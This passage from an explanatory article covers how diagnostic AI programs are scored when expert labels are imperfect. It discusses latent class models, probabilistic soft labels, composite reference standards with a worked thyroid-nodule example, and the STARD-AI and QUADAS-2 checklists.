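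The same is true without the simplifying assumptions. Two raters who answer yes or no can produce four combinations of answers. The counts of these combinations must add up to the total number of cases, so they give only three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. Three raters produce eight combinations and so seven independent numbers, which matches the seven unknowns but leaves no way to check from these data whether the raters' errors were independent. Even then, two solutions fit, one in which the raters are better than chance and one in which they are worse, and researchers have to assume the first.

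The method can give badly wrong estimates when readers share errors. Suppose B and C trained together and always give the same answer, though they are still right on only 70% of nodules. The majority vote always matches their answer, so the first round estimates that B and C are perfect and that A, the best reader of the three, is right on only 66%. Later rounds don't change these estimates.

The hidden class is thus whatever the raters tend to agree on, which need not be cancer. The latent class analysis in the Seoul experiment missed more than a quarter of the confirmed cancers, and reweighting cannot recover a cancer that none of the ten radiologists had reason to mark. Similarly, the organisers of the breast cancer slide dataset described earlier inferred labels with a Dawid–Skene-type procedure, and Olayinka treats those labels as a product of the model, not as verified biological truth.

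Some latent class models allow for related errors. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, cites evidence that models with different assumptions about how errors are related all fit the data well but give different sensitivities and specificities. A good fit therefore doesn't show which model is right. Bayesian versions add outside information, such as earlier estimates of a rater's accuracy, and their estimates depend on how good that information is.

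### Replacing one diagnosis with a distribution

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) keeps the experts' disagreement in the score rather than trying to resolve it. The test data are photographs of skin problems, which a program must sort into 419 conditions. Several dermatologists looked at each case and listed the conditions they thought possible, most likely first.

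Earlier studies turned these lists into one label. They gave a condition one point for first place on a list, half a point for second and a third of a point for third, and treated the condition with the most points as the correct answer.

In one case, six dermatologists ranked possible diagnoses for a skin growth. Three ranked hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, first or joint first. Two ranked melanoma first or joint first, but five included it in their lists. If hemangioma became the only correct answer, a program would not be penalized for leaving out melanoma.

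Stutz and colleagues instead describe each case by a set of probabilities, one for each condition. Because six opinions are a small sample, they use a statistical model to draw 1,000 sets that fit the dermatologists' lists, and note the most probable condition in each. For this growth, it is hemangioma in some sets and melanoma in others.

They then count how often that leading condition is among a program's three suggestions. One program suggested hemangioma and two kinds of mole, and was right in 70% of the sets under one statistical model and 52% under a second, which turns the lists into probabilities differently. Another program suggested both hemangioma and melanoma, and was right in at least 99% under either model. The two programs would have tied if hemangioma had been the only label.

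The spread of the 1,000 sets depends on how much the researchers trust the dermatologists. Stutz and colleagues could not measure the right level of trust, so they repeated the calculation with different levels. With complete trust, the method gives the same result as using a single label.

In the 2023 version, the leading diagnosis was noticeably uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. Scoring against a single label usually overstated the four programs' accuracy, and accuracy fell as the assumed trust in the dermatologists fell. Even with trust held fixed, a program's accuracy differed by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable sets. The programs did much worse when they had to name the two or three most likely conditions exactly, and the programs' ranking also changed. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty, but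 many cases could still belong to more than one group.

Stutz and colleagues distinguish uncertainty from the labelling, which more or better-trained dermatologists could reduce, from uncertainty in the photograph itself, which would remain. Their method does not fully separate the two. It uses only the dermatologists' answers, so it treats a difficult photograph on which six dermatologists happened to agree the same as an easy one.

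### Scoring a program against rater probabilities

*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to yes-or-no findings by changing the AUC. If three of five radiologists call a nodule malignant, it counts as 0.6 of a malignant nodule and 0.4 of a benign one.

Suppose five radiologists judge four nodules. All five call the first nodule malignant, three the second, two the third and none the fourth. Three programs each rank the nodules from most to least suspicious.

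| Program | Ranking, by number of radiologists who called the nodule malignant | AUC against the majority vote | Soft AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Y | 5, 2, 3, 0 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Z | 3, 5, 2, 0 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The soft AUC adds up a weight for every pair of nodules. Program X ranks the second nodule above the third, and the weight for that pair is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the chance that the second is malignant and the third benign. The weights of all six pairs add up to 3.36. The fractions add up to two malignant and two benign nodules, so dividing by 2 × 2 = 4 gives a soft AUC of 0.84. Even the ideal ranking cannot reach 1, because the radiologists were split on two of the nodules.

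Program Z scores higher than program Y under the majority vote, which does not penalise Z for ranking a disputed nodule above a unanimous one. Y scores higher under the soft AUC, because its only mistake was to swap two nodules on which the radiologists were nearly evenly split.

Lionetti and colleagues compared four image-recognition networks on nine tasks, six with chest radiographs and three with skin lesions. Absolute scores fell, and the leading network often changed. They measured how well the ordinary AUC predicted the soft one using R², which is 1 for a perfect match. It ranged from 0.47 to 0.98 across the tasks, but with only four networks per task, each value rests on four points. (The lowest belongs to the task of finding a pneumothorax, but the paper's table and text disagree about which of two radiograph collections it came from.)

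They also found that the networks' ranking was more stable under the soft measures when they resampled the raters' answers. This helps anyone choosing between networks, although a stable ranking can still be wrong, and the raters in the skin tasks were groups of students.

A related proposal is that a program's stated confidence should match the spread of expert opinion. If 60% of dermatologists would call a photograph melanoma, the program should give melanoma a probability of 60%. Adjusting its confidence to fit majority labels pushes that probability towards 100%. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) measures the gap between programs' confidence and the spread of opinion on about 25,000 skin images. An adjustment that needs only the majority labels cut the average gap from 18.7% to 9.3% on one network, but only from 17.0% to 15.5% on another.

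The experiment used simulated dermatologists because no set of individual readings exists for these images. The researchers generated nine opinions per image from a table of how often dermatologists confuse each pair of conditions. Every melanoma therefore had the same chance of being mistaken for a given condition, whether its photograph was typical or hard to diagnose. The experiment shows that the adjustment can recover uncertainty that the researchers built in, but real dermatologists may behave differently.

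The earlier recommendation by Elangovan and colleagues, to report results separately for each level of agreement, needs no new measure.

All these measures are still based on opinion. The share of radiologists who say "malignant" estimates the chance that the next radiologist would say so, not the chance that the patient has cancer. If a cancer lies hidden behind the heart and all five radiologists call the image normal, the label puts the probability of cancer at zero, just as it would if they were right. A program that gives the image a score of 0.4 is then penalized, although its score is closer to the truth.

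Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every ground truth through their choices of labellers, categories and instruments. In one example, researchers classified the surface of Mars with 74% accuracy when they used 14 types of terrain and 92% when they used five. In another, a widely used collection of mushroom descriptions lists species of unknown edibility as poisonous, and nobody recorded which ones.

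A majority vote loses information in the same way if the researchers discard the individual answers. Lionetti and colleagues recommend publishing them, which would let others apply any of these methods later. Högberg and colleagues' argument does not imply that all standards are equally good. A pathologist's label also involves choices, but it draws on information that the radiologists and the program did not have and that no weighting of the radiologists' votes can supply.

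### Combining several kinds of evidence

A composite reference standard combines several imperfect tests using a rule fixed in advance. Pneumococcal pneumonia is a common example, because doctors often diagnose it from cultures of blood, sputum and other samples, none of which detects every case. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that leaving the index test out of the rule avoids incorporation bias. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* recommends that researchers state when they have used a composite standard and how they dealt with its limits.

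The rule for combining tests matters as much as the tests. Suppose two tests each have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, with independent errors. If either positive result is enough, the composite finds 91% of cases and has a specificity of about 90%. If both must be positive, it finds only 49% of cases but has a specificity of 99.75%. Where the condition is rare, the second rule may well be better for measuring a program's sensitivity, for the same reason as with a panel's voting rule.

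Patients in nodule studies rarely all have the same tests, so a study needs a rule for which evidence to use for each patient. A reasonable plan is to use tissue results where they exist, then follow-up of a length fixed in advance, then a blinded panel for the remaining patients, and to report results separately for each source.

Suppose researchers run a program on the stored scans of 1,000 thyroid nodules. Surgeons had removed 300 of the nodules. Another 560 had benign cytology and five years of records, including a cancer registry search. For 100 more, a panel of three thyroid specialists reviewed the patients' records without seeing the program's output. Nobody could classify the remaining 40.

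| Source of the label | Malignant | Marked by the program | Benign | Cleared by the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical histopathology | 120 | 108 (90%) | 180 | 108 (60%) |
| Cytology and follow-up | 4 | 2 (50%) | 556 | 500 (90%) |
| Blinded panel | 16 | 15 (94%) | 84 | 63 (75%) |
| All three | 140 | 125 (89%) | 820 | 671 (82%) |

The overall specificity of 82% depends on how many patients had surgery. The same program would have a lower specificity at a hospital that operates more often, because the benign nodules that surgeons remove are mostly ones that look suspicious. A single combined result does not show this, or that the 50% in the second row comes from only four cancers.

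The 40 unresolved nodules also affect the sensitivity estimate. Suppose the program marked 15 of them. If those 15 were the only cancers among the 40, the program's sensitivity would be 140 out of 155, or 90%. If the 25 unmarked nodules were the only cancers, it would be 125 out of 165, or 76%. Reporting this range is more honest than dropping the 40 nodules from the study.

The researchers could also have the panel judge some of the 300 removed nodules without knowing the pathology. This would estimate the panel's error rates, which Staquet's formula needs. The estimates would be imperfect, because surgically removed nodules differ from those the panel normally judges.

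This design mixes reference standards, so it avoids differential verification only if the program's result did not influence who had surgery. If it did, researchers need a statistical adjustment such as the Begg–Greenes correction. The 2019 review listed 51 methods for studies in which some patients lack a definitive diagnosis, but found that few had been used in published clinical work, perhaps because they are complicated.

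### What STARD-AI asks for

STARD-AI, the reporting checklist for diagnostic studies of AI, appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 15 September 2025. Sounderajah and colleagues consulted more than 240 people with an interest in such studies. The checklist has 40 items, of which 18 are new or differ from the 2015 version. *AUDIT-AI — STARD-AI 2025 reporting checklist* paraphrases all 40 to show how a study of software that detects AI-written text meets them.

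The main new item on labels covers who annotated the data, their expertise and the procedure they followed. Most of the other items on the reference standard are unchanged from the 2015 version. The next table shows how the researchers in the invented composite study might respond to these items.

| What the checklist asks | Answer in the invented study |
|---|---|
| Who labelled the data, and how? | Pathologists (300 nodules), cytology and registry records (560), three specialists (100) |
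| Why this reference standard? | Surgery on nodules that look harmless would expose patients to needless risk |
| Did the researchers set the categories in advance? | Yes, including that NIFTP counts as benign and that follow-up lasts five years |
| Did the people setting the labels know the test's results? | No |
| What happened to indeterminate or missing results? | 40 nodules had no verdict, so sensitivity could lie between 76% and 90% |
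| How much time passed between the test and the reference standard, and did the patient have treatment in between? | The time from scan to surgery, given separately from the length of follow-up |
| How do the test's results compare with the reference standard? | A two-by-two table for each source of labels |

Other items cover how patients moved through the study, shown in a diagram, and whether the data match the program's intended patients. The diagram lets readers see how many patients never had a biopsy.

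Checklists of this kind seem to help. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* cites evaluations showing that reports of diagnostic studies became more complete after STARD first appeared in 2003. But STARD-AI covers only what researchers disclose, so a study whose labels came from one radiologist could satisfy every item by saying so. In the AUDIT-AI team's paraphrase, no item directly requires researchers to report how often the labellers disagreed or whether they saw the same image as the program. Careful researchers would report both under the item on procedure.

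### How reviewers rate the risk of bias

Reviewers who pool published studies usually judge them with QUADAS-2, a tool from 2011. It covers patient selection, the index test, the reference standard, and flow and timing. Reviewers answer a few questions in each area and rate the risk of bias as low, high or unclear.

Reviewers using QUADAS-2 judge whether the reference standard is likely to classify the target condition correctly, and whether the people interpreting it were unaware of the index test's results. For flow and timing, they check whether the interval between the two tests was appropriate, whether all patients had a reference standard, whether they all had the same one, and whether the analysis included everyone. They judge separately whether the condition that the reference standard defines matches the review question. A study that uses "suspicious on ultrasound" as its target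 could have a low risk of bias and still be of little use in a review of cancer detection.

Some of the studies described earlier would fail on these questions. The animal radiograph study fails the question about blinding because the software's own vote counted towards the consensus. The South African breast study fails the question about whether all patients had a reference standard, since most women the program rated low risk had no further tests. The invented composite study would also be rated lower for using several reference standards, although that was the best way to include patients who did not need surgery. QUADAS-2 ratings describe where bias could enter, but reviewers still have to work out its size and direction.

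QUADAS-2 is weakest at detecting errors that the reference standard shares with the index test. None of its questions covers whether both relied on the same image. The seven chest radiologists in Seoul did not see the program's output, and a reviewer might reasonably accept their majority vote as likely to be correct. The reviewer would then rate the reference standard as having a low risk of bias, even though it missed 31% of the cancers and overstated the program's sensitivity by 12 points.

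Several STARD-AI researchers proposed QUADAS-AI, a version for AI studies, in 2021, and a protocol for developing it followed in 2024. It builds on the same four areas and adds AI-specific concerns, such as where the images came from and whether the program was tested on data from outside its development. Until a tool covers shared information directly, reviewers can apply the first QUADAS-2 question more strictly and rate a panel as high risk when the target condition is cancer and the panel read only the image that the program read.
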